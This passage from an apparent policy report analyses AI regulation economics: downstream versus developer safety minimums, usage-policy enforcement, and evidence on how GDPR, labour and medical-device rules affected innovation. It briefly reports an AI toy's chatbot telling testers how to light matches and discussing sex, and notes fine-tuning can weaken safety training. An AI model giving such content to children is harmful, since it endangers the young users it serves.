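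*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither company has a complete picture of the system. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. The 40-person hiring firm could do the same by training a model on job applications, and might never notice. The developer cannot test every such change in advance. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 in 2023.

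Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to require developers to limit the risks from later modifications. They would regulate downstream businesses directly only where those businesses could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this choice mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their analysis, a developer and a downstream firm first agree how to share the revenue from a product, which rises as the product becomes safer. The developer then does its safety work, and the downstream firm adds to it. Each pays for its own work, and doubling the work quadruples the cost. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both.

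Their main finding is that a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Without the rule, a developer that neglects safety loses revenue. With the rule, the downstream firm must bring the product up to the minimum, so the developer can stop working on safety and still collect its share of the revenue.

An invented example shows how this happens. Call the developer's safety work *a*, the downstream firm's work *b* and the total *s*, so that s = a + b. The developer moves first, and the two companies earn:

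developer: 4s − a²

downstream firm: 5 + 2s − b²

The 4 and the 2 are the agreed shares of the income that each unit of safety brings in. The 5 is income that does not depend on safety, and the squares are the costs. Without rules, the developer stops at a = 2 because further work would cost it more than that work would earn. For the same reason, the downstream firm stops at b = 1, and total safety is 3.

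Now suppose a law forbids the downstream firm to sell a product with safety below 2.5, a level the product already exceeds. If the developer does nothing, the firm must supply all 2.5 itself, and the developer earns 4 × 2.5 = 10 instead of 8. The developer therefore stops work, and safety falls to 2.5. The firm's payoff drops from 10 to 3.75, which is still better than closing.

| Rule in the invented example | a | b | Total safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
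|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Downstream firm must reach s = 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Downstream firm must reach s = 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 12.80 | 1.16 |
| Developer must reach a = 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 7.96 | 10.40 |
| Developer must reach a = 2.2, downstream firm b = 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8.76 | 10.36 |

Any downstream minimum between 2 and 3 backfires in this example. With a minimum below 2, the developer would earn less than 8 by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. A minimum above 3 raises safety, but at a high cost. Two of the rules in the table produce safety of 3.2, which costs 10.24 when the downstream firm does all the work and 5.84 when the two companies share it.

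Minimums on both companies leave both better off, because each company's work also earns money for the other. They might try to get the same result by agreeing that the developer will do 2.2 and the firm 1.2. But once the developer has done its part, the firm earns 10.40 by stopping at 1 and only 10.36 by keeping its promise. The developer would then get 7.96, less than the 8 it earns with no deal, so it has no reason to start. A legal minimum makes the firm's promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

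Their proof of backfiring holds for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, as long as costs rise in the way described. But it shows only that some weak rule will backfire, and the loss may be tiny. In their worked case, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The loss is larger when the developer takes more of the revenue. They also computed nearly 50,000 cases in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired there too, mostly when the minimum applied mainly to the downstream firm and was just below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

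### Why another analysis finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds more favourable results for downstream rules. In the paper's model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose reputations can suffer if their chatbots give customers bad legal advice. Safety work means collecting more training examples. Examples the developer collects help every business it supplies, while those a travel agency collects help only that agency but suit its needs better.

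In this analysis, a minimum safety requirement on downstream businesses has no effect if it is below the existing level of safety. A higher minimum makes the businesses do more, and the developer never does less than before. If the minimum is too strict, the businesses may stop using the AI model. Too strict a minimum on the developer can drive it out of the market. In the earlier example, a developer required to supply a = 5 while the firm stayed at b = 1 would lose money and withdraw.

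The two analyses disagree mainly because they assume the companies negotiate over money at different times. In the analysis by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before the developer does any work, so the developer loses nothing when the downstream firm's costs rise. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer works first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it has neglected safety, the downstream firm faces expensive safety work and can afford to pay less, so the developer gets a lower fee.

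The rule in the invented example no longer backfires if the timing changes. The companies' joint income is still 5 + 6s, but the developer now chooses *a* before the two agree on a fixed fee. That fee splits equally what will remain of the income after the firm's costs. Without a rule, the developer chooses a = 1.5 and the firm b = 3, for a total of 4.5. Under a minimum of 4, a developer that did nothing would save 2.25 in costs, but the amount to be shared would fall from 23 to 13. The developer's half would fall by 5, so it keeps working. Under a minimum of 6, it raises its work to 2, because that now spares the firm more expensive work.

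Tsoy attributes the disagreement partly to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use. The revised example keeps that formula, yet the backfiring still disappears, which suggests that the timing matters more.

Neither timing fits every business relationship. A developer that sets its price after training a model is closer to Tsoy's case, while one that has promised a partner a fixed share of sales is closer to the other case. But customers will pay more for a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. If the hiring firm cannot tell how carefully the developer tested its model, the developer can test less without lowering its price, and a weak downstream rule could still backfire.

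Tsoy also finds that, if left to the market, the developer may do too little safety work. Its customers would gain from more of this work, but because each negotiates separately, the developer does not receive the full value. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the downstream businesses to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit.

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study a different question: which policies benefit consumers when one developer supplies two competing businesses. Their results therefore do not contradict either analysis. They assume that there are no safety minimums and that the quality of the original model is fixed. The developer chooses only what to charge for customising and using the model, so it has no safety work to neglect.

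They find that stronger price competition helps consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. When both are cheap, lower prices give downstream businesses less reason to improve their products, and consumers lose more in quality than they save. Subsidies for computing are worth their cost only when both are cheap. Stronger competition on quality, which a government can encourage by punishing false claims about AI products, always helps consumers in this analysis. However, it also raises the developer's profit and lowers the profits of downstream businesses, so a policy aimed at those businesses can enrich their supplier, as in the invented example.

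### What the analyses leave out

All three analyses focus on a single developer, although real businesses can often switch to another. Tsoy briefly considers competition between developers and concludes that it would lower fees without changing the amount of safety work, as long as switching is hard enough for developers to make a profit.

The difference is bigger when businesses build on an open-weight model. Tsoy expects less safety work in total in that case, because no developer earns fees for work that benefits all the businesses. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, find that how strictly a regulator defines "open-source" can significantly change a developer's decision about release. An exemption for open models may therefore move safety work downstream, to companies that are less able to do it.

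Perfect enforcement is a more doubtful assumption, as New York City's hiring law showed. Suppose the developer in the invented example trusts the downstream minimum of 2.5 and stops work, but the firm ignores the rule and stays at b = 1. Safety then falls from 3 to 1. If the developer expects this, it keeps working and safety stays at 3. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the reassuring result about downstream rules does not extend to the dangers that American frontier laws address.

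Testing for backfiring would require a rule that binds only downstream businesses and a measure of developers' safety work before and after it. California's companion chatbot law comes fairly close, since it binds only the company that offers the chatbot. Researchers could compare how the models sold to such companies responded to suicidal messages before and after the law took effect in January 2026. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. The results would be hard to interpret because lawsuits also gave developers a reason to improve during the same period, and because some developers, including OpenAI, also sell chatbots directly to the public.

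### Contracts

In the invented example, the downstream firm breaks its promise because nobody can enforce it. A contract could solve this without a new law if each company can check what the other has done. The downstream firm might agree to run a fixed set of crisis conversations through its companion app every month and send the developer the results. The developer might agree to give 60 days' notice before it replaces the model. A promise to "take reasonable care" would be much harder to check.

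However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide losses between the companies but leave out the person harmed. Drawing on the economics of accident law, it argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can reduce the harm, any that bears no liability will do too little to prevent it. A contract that makes the companion business pay for all losses could therefore have the same effect as a weak downstream rule.

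Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability differently would change only the fee that developers charge downstream companies. If a developer had to pay part of the damages, it would charge more, and both sides would do as much safety work as before. But this result assumes that the companies negotiate the fee and the downstream safety work together, and a 40-person firm usually has to accept a developer's standard terms. If one serious claim could bankrupt the firm, its promise to cover the developer's losses is also worth little. For small downstream businesses, then, who is legally liable probably does affect how much safety work gets done.

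### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a developer's model. The developer can enforce the policy by cutting off access, which is much faster than a lawsuit.

In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, had told PIRG's testers how to find and light matches and had discussed sex in detail. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, suspended FoloToy within days. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported that OpenAI said its rules apply to every developer using its service and that it monitors and enforces them. Here, though, OpenAI acted after outside testers had made the problem public.

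Despite the suspension, FoloToy put its Kumma bear back on sale with what it called stronger filters after pausing sales and reviewing its products, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. AFP reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. The new filters may have made the toy safer, but OpenAI's policy no longer applied to it, whereas a law on children's toys would have applied whichever model the bear used.

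Developers can also cut off the wrong customer. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company, after automated systems and then staff concluded that Belo had broken its usage policy. Anthropic's message did not identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken. Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours later, and Belo's chief technology officer called the suspension a false positive, according to Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts*. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching meant losing its conversation history.

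Commercial rivalry can make it hard to judge a developer's motives for cutting off a customer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought. It said it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The concern may be genuine, but Musk's xAI also competes with OpenAI.

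A law that relied on usage policies could require developers to give specific reasons for a suspension and offer a quick appeal to a human reviewer. It could also require advance notice, except where waiting would endanger someone. Even then, these policies would work only against misuse that the developer can detect on models it runs itself. A developer might notice a toy describing how to light matches, but would have trouble detecting age bias in the hiring tool because it does not know which applicants got interviews.

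### Required information

The EU already requires developers to document their models for the businesses that build on them, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an AI system's original provider must cooperate with a company that puts it to a high-risk use. For a business that modifies a model, the most useful addition would be tests to rerun afterwards. The developer could supply 200 requests that the original model handles safely. If the modified version fails 30 of them, the business knows that its training has made the model less safe.

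Sharing such information takes little effort because the developer prepares it only once. If 18,000 customers each needed 20 hours to discover the same weakness, a single warning would save them 360,000 hours in total. The information would also help customers recognise a safer model and pay more for it, and Tsoy's result depends on that incentive. A detailed list of weaknesses could also help attackers, so developers might give the most sensitive parts only to customers whose identity they have checked.

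Businesses also need to send information back to developers. If the companion business reports that long conversations make the model more willing to discuss self-harm, the developer can fix the model and warn its other customers. The business may hesitate to report this because a family's lawyers could later use the report to argue that it knew of the danger. A legislature could reduce that fear by limiting how courts use reports that businesses make promptly, but this would make it harder for some families to prove their case.

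Neither company has to act on what it learns unless another rule requires it. For the companion, a legislature could require the developer to test how its model responds to suicidal messages, and the business to test the finished app and provide crisis referrals. These duties would help only if they required more than the companies already do. If the developer already runs 500 such tests, a legal minimum of 100 would not benefit it or the teenager.

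## Measured effects of regulation on innovation and adoption

Laufer and Tsoy disagree in theory about how downstream rules affect safety work. Measurements of real companies could settle part of the dispute, but almost none exist for AI rules. The best studies of regulation and innovation concern privacy, employment and medical devices, so their relevance depends on how closely those rules resemble the ones for AI.

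### Five outcomes in one word

People use "innovation" to mean research, new products, the entry of new firms, investment, or adoption by users. A single rule, such as a law requiring sellers of hiring tools to test them for age bias every year, can increase some of these and reduce others.

| Outcome | Common measures | What the law might do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Patents, papers, research spending | Raise it, if firms develop better tests |
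| New products | Launches and withdrawals | Reduce them, if some tools no longer cover their costs |
| Entry | New companies | Reduce it, because a newcomer pays for tests before it has customers |
| Investment | Number and size of funding deals | Move money from small firms to larger ones |
| Adoption | Share of employers using the tools | Raise it if employers trust tested tools, or reduce it if prices rise |

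The law could appear to help innovation when measured by patents and hurt it when measured by start-ups, and both findings could be correct. None of the five measures covers whether older applicants got fairer treatment.

### Why AI laws are hard to evaluate

Most of the laws are too new for their effects on innovation and adoption to be measured. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and neither Colorado's replacement law nor the EU's duties for hiring tools have taken effect.

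Frontier laws also cover very few companies. If a law covers ten developers and two of them launch fewer models the next year, the cause could be a failed training run or a shortage of chips rather than the law. Among ten thousand companies, such chance events would roughly cancel out.

The laws also arrived during an investment boom. AI takes nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) attributes about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment to very large deals, and one such deal can raise the total even while hundreds of small firms struggle. In the same paper, the median of an AI hiring index across 27 countries rose from −4.32 in 2023 to 6.80 in 2024. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so anyone who compared only the years before and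 after could credit the Act with the rise in hiring.

Economists usually address this problem by comparing the change in a regulated place with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the regulation. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that, over a decade, venture capital averaged 0.2 percent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. If a boom raises American investment faster because American funds have more money, the method will wrongly attribute the difference in growth to a European law.

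### What a privacy law did to apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. It is the most studied example of a broad European rule for digital products, although it is not an AI law.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent. In the paper's economic model, the lower rate of entry eventually reduces consumers' benefit from apps by 32 percent.

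They explain the fall in entry with a simple condition. A developer launches an app if the revenue it expects, r, is greater than the cost of development, C. The GDPR raised the cost to a higher level, C₁, and reduced revenue by an amount Δ, partly because advertisers pay less when they know less about users. After the law, a developer launches only if:

r − Δ > C₁

Suppose a developer expects €10,000 in revenue from an app that costs €8,000 to build. If a law raises the cost to €9,000 and cuts the revenue by €1,500, the developer would lose €500 and so doesn't build the app. If the same app were already on sale, the developer would have only the extra €1,000 to pay and would keep selling it. A law can therefore prevent products that it would not have removed from the market, and products that were never built are harder to count.

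Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the disappearances. Janßen and colleagues had no control group and concluded that no change in Google's policies coincided with the drop. But according to the reply, Google was carrying out its first large purge of outdated apps at about that time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

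The purge probably explains a large part of the disappearances, so one third is too high an estimate of the law's effect, but the law still had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business, though those who answered may have exaggerated their difficulties.

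The GDPR most resembles the EU's rules on high-risk AI uses, because both cover many small firms. It has little in common with SB 53, which does not apply to small app developers. But the GDPR also reduced advertising revenue, whereas the AI Act's documentation and testing duties mostly add costs.

### What it did to investors

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares 21,726 funding deals for technology ventures in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Ventures up to three years old were affected most.

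These figures measure the change in European deals relative to American ones, so the number of European deals may not have fallen. If weekly deals had risen from 100 to 125 in America and from 100 to 103 in Europe, the relative fall would still be 17.6 percent. The data stop about four months after the law took effect, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

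The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also compares Europe with the rest of the world and still finds a fall in investment. It reports a much smaller effect between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when companies had to comply. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone. This matters because a lead investor normally does most of the work of judging a young company.

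This study is also about privacy, not AI. Its closest parallel is again the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the timing suggests investors may react most when those rules start to apply. It is weak evidence about rules for frontier developers, because they raise billions of dollars from a few large backers and rarely lack offers of funding.

### Staying small to avoid a rule

Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that companies might stay just below a compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a similar worry about SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, where critics see an abrupt jump in obligations.

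French employment law has long imposed extra duties on firms that reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other things. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* used data on French firms to test whether these duties affected patenting, so its evidence concerns labour law rather than AI regulation.

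The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Since firms of that size might differ in other ways, the study also examined how firms responded when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. In the study's economic model, the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

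The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that grows past 50 employees through a small improvement gains little and takes on all the new duties, so firms near the threshold pursue only ideas big enough to help them grow well beyond it.

SB 53's revenue threshold works the same way but should matter to far fewer firms. Suppose a frontier developer with $480 million in revenue earns 10 percent profit on additional sales and would pay $6 million a year to comply with the law's extra duties. Growing to $520 million would add $4 million in profit but $6 million in compliance costs, so the developer might hold back. Growing to $600 million would add $12 million in profit, and the law would no longer be a reason to stay small. Few AI companies will be that close to the threshold, and those that are usually hope to grow much faster. The French result is a better guide to laws that exempt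 ordinary small businesses, as the Texas bill HB 1709 would have done, because thousands of firms are near those thresholds.

### Being first in the queue

Requiring approval before sale also delays products. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve medical devices. Review took 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for the first device of its kind than for the next one, which implies reviews of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

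In an earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2014) found that approval times for medical devices depended on whether the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would evaluate one. The novelty of the technology hardly affected them. Once the FDA had published guidance, approval times for later devices fell by about 40 percent. Firms short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers, perhaps because they could not afford to wait while officials worked out a procedure.

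These were physical devices such as heart stents, not AI models, but the situation resembles the American reviews of 2026, in which companies faced a framework that the government had not published. SB 53 is different because it doesn't make anyone wait for permission. The reviews that Gottheimer and Lawler propose would last at most 60 days, far less than the FDA's. But a developer's lead is much shorter than a device maker's. A wait of 7.2 months would be more than twice the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones in December.

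Even in medicine, the link between delay and innovation is less certain than it seems. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that delays under Europe's newer device rules reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports.

### When stricter or looser rules helped

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of established medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. When moderate-risk devices such as soft contact lenses no longer needed clinical trials, patent filings for them tripled relative to similar devices. When lower-risk products such as ventilator tubing no longer needed FDA clearance, filings rose by 40 percent, new entrants tripled, and the medical procedures that used them became 25 percent cheaper. Small and inexperienced firms gained most.

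Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly, and harmful incidents fell in the lower-risk group. Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain this, since FDA clearance had generally protected manufacturers from liability and they lost that protection when the rule ended. Larger firms, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt, improved most.

This study of medical devices is relevant to safe harbours for AI developers, which would give them the kind of protection that device makers lost. It also suggests that a regulator could drop pre-release tests for kinds of model with a long safety record. It doesn't support dropping them for the newest frontier models, because the FDA relaxed its rules only for devices it already understood.

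Stricter rules can also be worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States and the EU, which required less testing. Testing delayed products and made them more expensive to launch, but buyers also learned from it which ones worked. In their model, the American level of testing was about right, and the EU would have gained from more. The nearest AI equivalent is outside evaluation with published results, which would help firms choose a model. A secret government test would bring the same delay and expense but give buyers almost no information.

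Aghion and colleagues cite a study of employment law by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, which found more innovation in American states after they made it harder to dismiss workers. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them. SB 53's whistleblower protections are much narrower. They limit dismissal only after a report, so any similar effect would be small.

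Rules also change what people invent. After the French threshold, the remaining patents were more often for labour-saving machines. Rogers found that inventors emphasised safety more in their patents after the FDA loosened its rules. New apps collected less personal data after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

Miller and Tucker, cited by Jia and colleagues, found that US state privacy laws restricting the release of patients' information made hospitals significantly less likely to adopt electronic medical records. Lower adoption matters because a 10 percent increase could prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. These laws were not about AI, but rules on high-stakes uses could similarly keep a useful diagnostic tool out of a hospital, a loss that counts of patents or start-ups would not include.

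### What it costs to comply with AI laws

The most repeated cost estimate for the EU's AI Act is 17 percent. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes this as the most the Act is likely to add to the development cost of affected projects, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) applies it to the total cost of an AI system. Both took the figure from Laurer and colleagues, who published it in 2021, three years before the Act was final. It therefore cannot reflect the final text or the simpler procedures the EU adopted for smaller companies in 2026.

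Both papers also mention an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems. If the 40-person firm spent €1 million developing its hiring tool, €400,000 would add 40 percent to the cost, compared with 2 percent for a large competitor that spent €20 million. A percentage for the whole industry does not show this difference, which matters most for the entry of new firms.

The European Commission estimated that lighter documentation under the AI Act for small and medium-sized firms would save at least €225 million a year, Eunews reported in November 2025. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts savings at up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws. Both figures are forecasts, and neither measures the cost of the remaining duties.

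American estimates for rules on use vary even more. California officials expected a business to need 120 hours in the first year to assess the risks of its automated decisions. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* asked chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours. At $100 an hour, the officials' estimate comes to $12,000 and the chatbots' to as much as $58,000. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used the same method for AB 1018, a bill with very broad definitions, and estimated $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Officials may well underestimate such costs, but the chatbots' estimates are poor evidence of that because no one has compared them with the hours companies actually spent.

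No published estimate gives the cost of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act as a share of a developer's spending. For a rough idea of the likely scale, suppose a developer hires 20 specialists at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year, to write the framework, prepare the reports and handle incidents. By comparison, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million.

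| Compared with | $6 million is |
|---|---|
| One training run at the legal threshold | 6 percent |
| A year's revenue at the legal threshold, $500 million | 1.2 percent |
| The imaginary company's AI research, $600 million a year | 1 percent |
| The imaginary company's revenue, $2 billion a year | 0.3 percent |

The law's cost should shrink as a share of training costs as models grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that single training runs for large frontier models will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and $6 million would be less than 0.6 percent of that. The law probably costs less than $6 million, because most large developers already wrote most of the required documents. These figures leave out the cost of any launch delay, which could easily exceed the cost of the staff.

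### Surveys and early comparisons

Surveys of firms have added little evidence so far. According to ActuIA, investigators surveyed 113 European start-ups about the AI Act while it was still a draft and found the answers alarming. But 35 percent of the start-ups had not been familiar with the law before the survey. The answers are better evidence of anxiety about the law than of its costs, although anxiety alone can stop someone from founding a company.

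Early studies compared Europe with other places before and after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. They suggest that Europe gained fewer new AI start-ups than the United States, but that approvals of AI medical devices changed only briefly. ChatGPT, released 19 months after the proposal, set off a boom centred on American companies that could by itself explain the gap in start-ups. The comparisons also cannot measure the effect of duties that had not yet begun.

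The AI Act's timetable may soon allow a better test of its effects. Its high-risk rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027 but to medical devices only from August 2028. For those eight months, researchers could compare launches, funding and use of the two kinds of product within Europe, which would avoid differences between European and American investors. The test would still be imperfect, because firms may prepare early and the two markets differ. Researchers cannot measure the Act's effects from the few mentions of it on Hugging Face or from the delayed European launches, because neither has a comparison group.

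### How CCIA reached $600 billion

The largest estimate in the American debate comes from CCIA, a technology trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

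For the contracts, Wagener starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government will spend on professional services over the decade. He assumes that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, that preemption would increase adoption by 20 percent, and that contractors would pass on all the savings:

0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The 20 percent figure is an assumption that no study supports. The multiplication also works only if preemption leads 20 more workers in every 100 to start using AI. If 25 in 100 already used it and the number of users rose by 20 percent, only five more would start, and the saving would be less than $10 billion.

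The tax figure has a bigger problem. Wagener uses a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or $659 billion in that year. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP, so it would receive an extra $114 billion in 2035. Adding the smaller amounts for earlier years gives $561 billion.

But the 1.5 percent, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, is a forecast of AI's whole effect on the economy, and it doesn't measure the effect of preemption. CCIA's table compares an economy that has preemption and the entire gain from AI with one that has neither, so it assumes that AI will add nothing to American growth for ten years if state laws survive. The estimated benefit of preemption is proportional to the share of AI's gain that state laws are assumed to prevent.

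| Share of AI's economic gain that depends on preemption | Extra federal revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100 percent, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion |
| 10 percent | $56 billion |
| 1 percent | $5.6 billion |
| None | $0 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Wagener gives plausible reasons to rule out the last one, because vendors might delay products while they adapt them to each state, and insurers might charge more. He counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 but does not sort them by cost or measure whether any of them reduced adoption. The bills before Congress would override only some of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would keep state rules on deployers, the rules most likely to affect ordinary businesses that want to use AI.

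Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had put the savings at up to $269 billion. In that paper he assumed that AI made workers 25 percent more productive, so the saving on contracts was higher, at $65 billion. The tax revenue was much lower, at $204 billion, because he counted a constant $120 billion of extra GDP each year instead of a gain that grows over time. The estimate more than doubled between the two papers without any new evidence about state laws. Neither estimate accounts for any harm the laws prevent.

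Differing state rules on use can still hurt small firms. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that large companies can handle many different state laws while start-ups with little capital cannot. The article has no measurements, but the studies of venture capital and medical devices found that complicated rules hurt young or poor firms most.

### Policies said to cost almost nothing

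Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that safety need not come at the expense of innovation. They expect that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but they think nobody can predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules now. They want governments to prepare to regulate by collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. They write that these policies would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money because the stakes are so high.

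They oppose licensing for now and warn that early rules often miss their target. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they want disclosure first, to inform any later rules. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

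By rough estimates, complying with SB 53 takes about 1 percent of a large company's research budget, and the law imposes no waiting period. This makes it very different from the GDPR or an FDA review. The GDPR study also found a much smaller effect on investment before companies had to comply, which suggests that the prospect of stricter rules need not deter investors.

However, the email is a misleading measure, because someone has to run the tests, check the results and get a lawyer's approval before sending it. A policy can also cost little because it changes little, as when it requires documents that companies already write. Winter and Bullock say that measures that would give the government more information, such as audits, are "not quite as light-touch". They expect the burden to stay fairly small if the audits are well designed, but Illinois's audits will not test that until 2028.

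Another of their proposals, that agencies rather than legislatures define which models a law covers, conflicts more directly with the evidence. They want the definition to keep up with the technology. But with a fixed threshold, a newcomer with no revenue knows that it is exempt. If an agency could lower the threshold at any time, investors would have to allow for that. Winter and Bullock accept that SB 1047 probably gained its $100 million cost test to reassure start-ups, but they think flexibility is worth some loss of certainty. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by announcing changes a year ahead.

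The essay's case for hiring more experts is stronger. Approval times for medical devices fell by about 40 percent when officials wrote down their requirements, which takes staff who understand the product. But a government that can test models can also block them, as happened to models used by Anthropic's customers in June 2026, two months after the essay appeared. Whether preparation stays cheap for companies depends on legal limits on how officials may use what they learn, and hiring experts does not create those limits.
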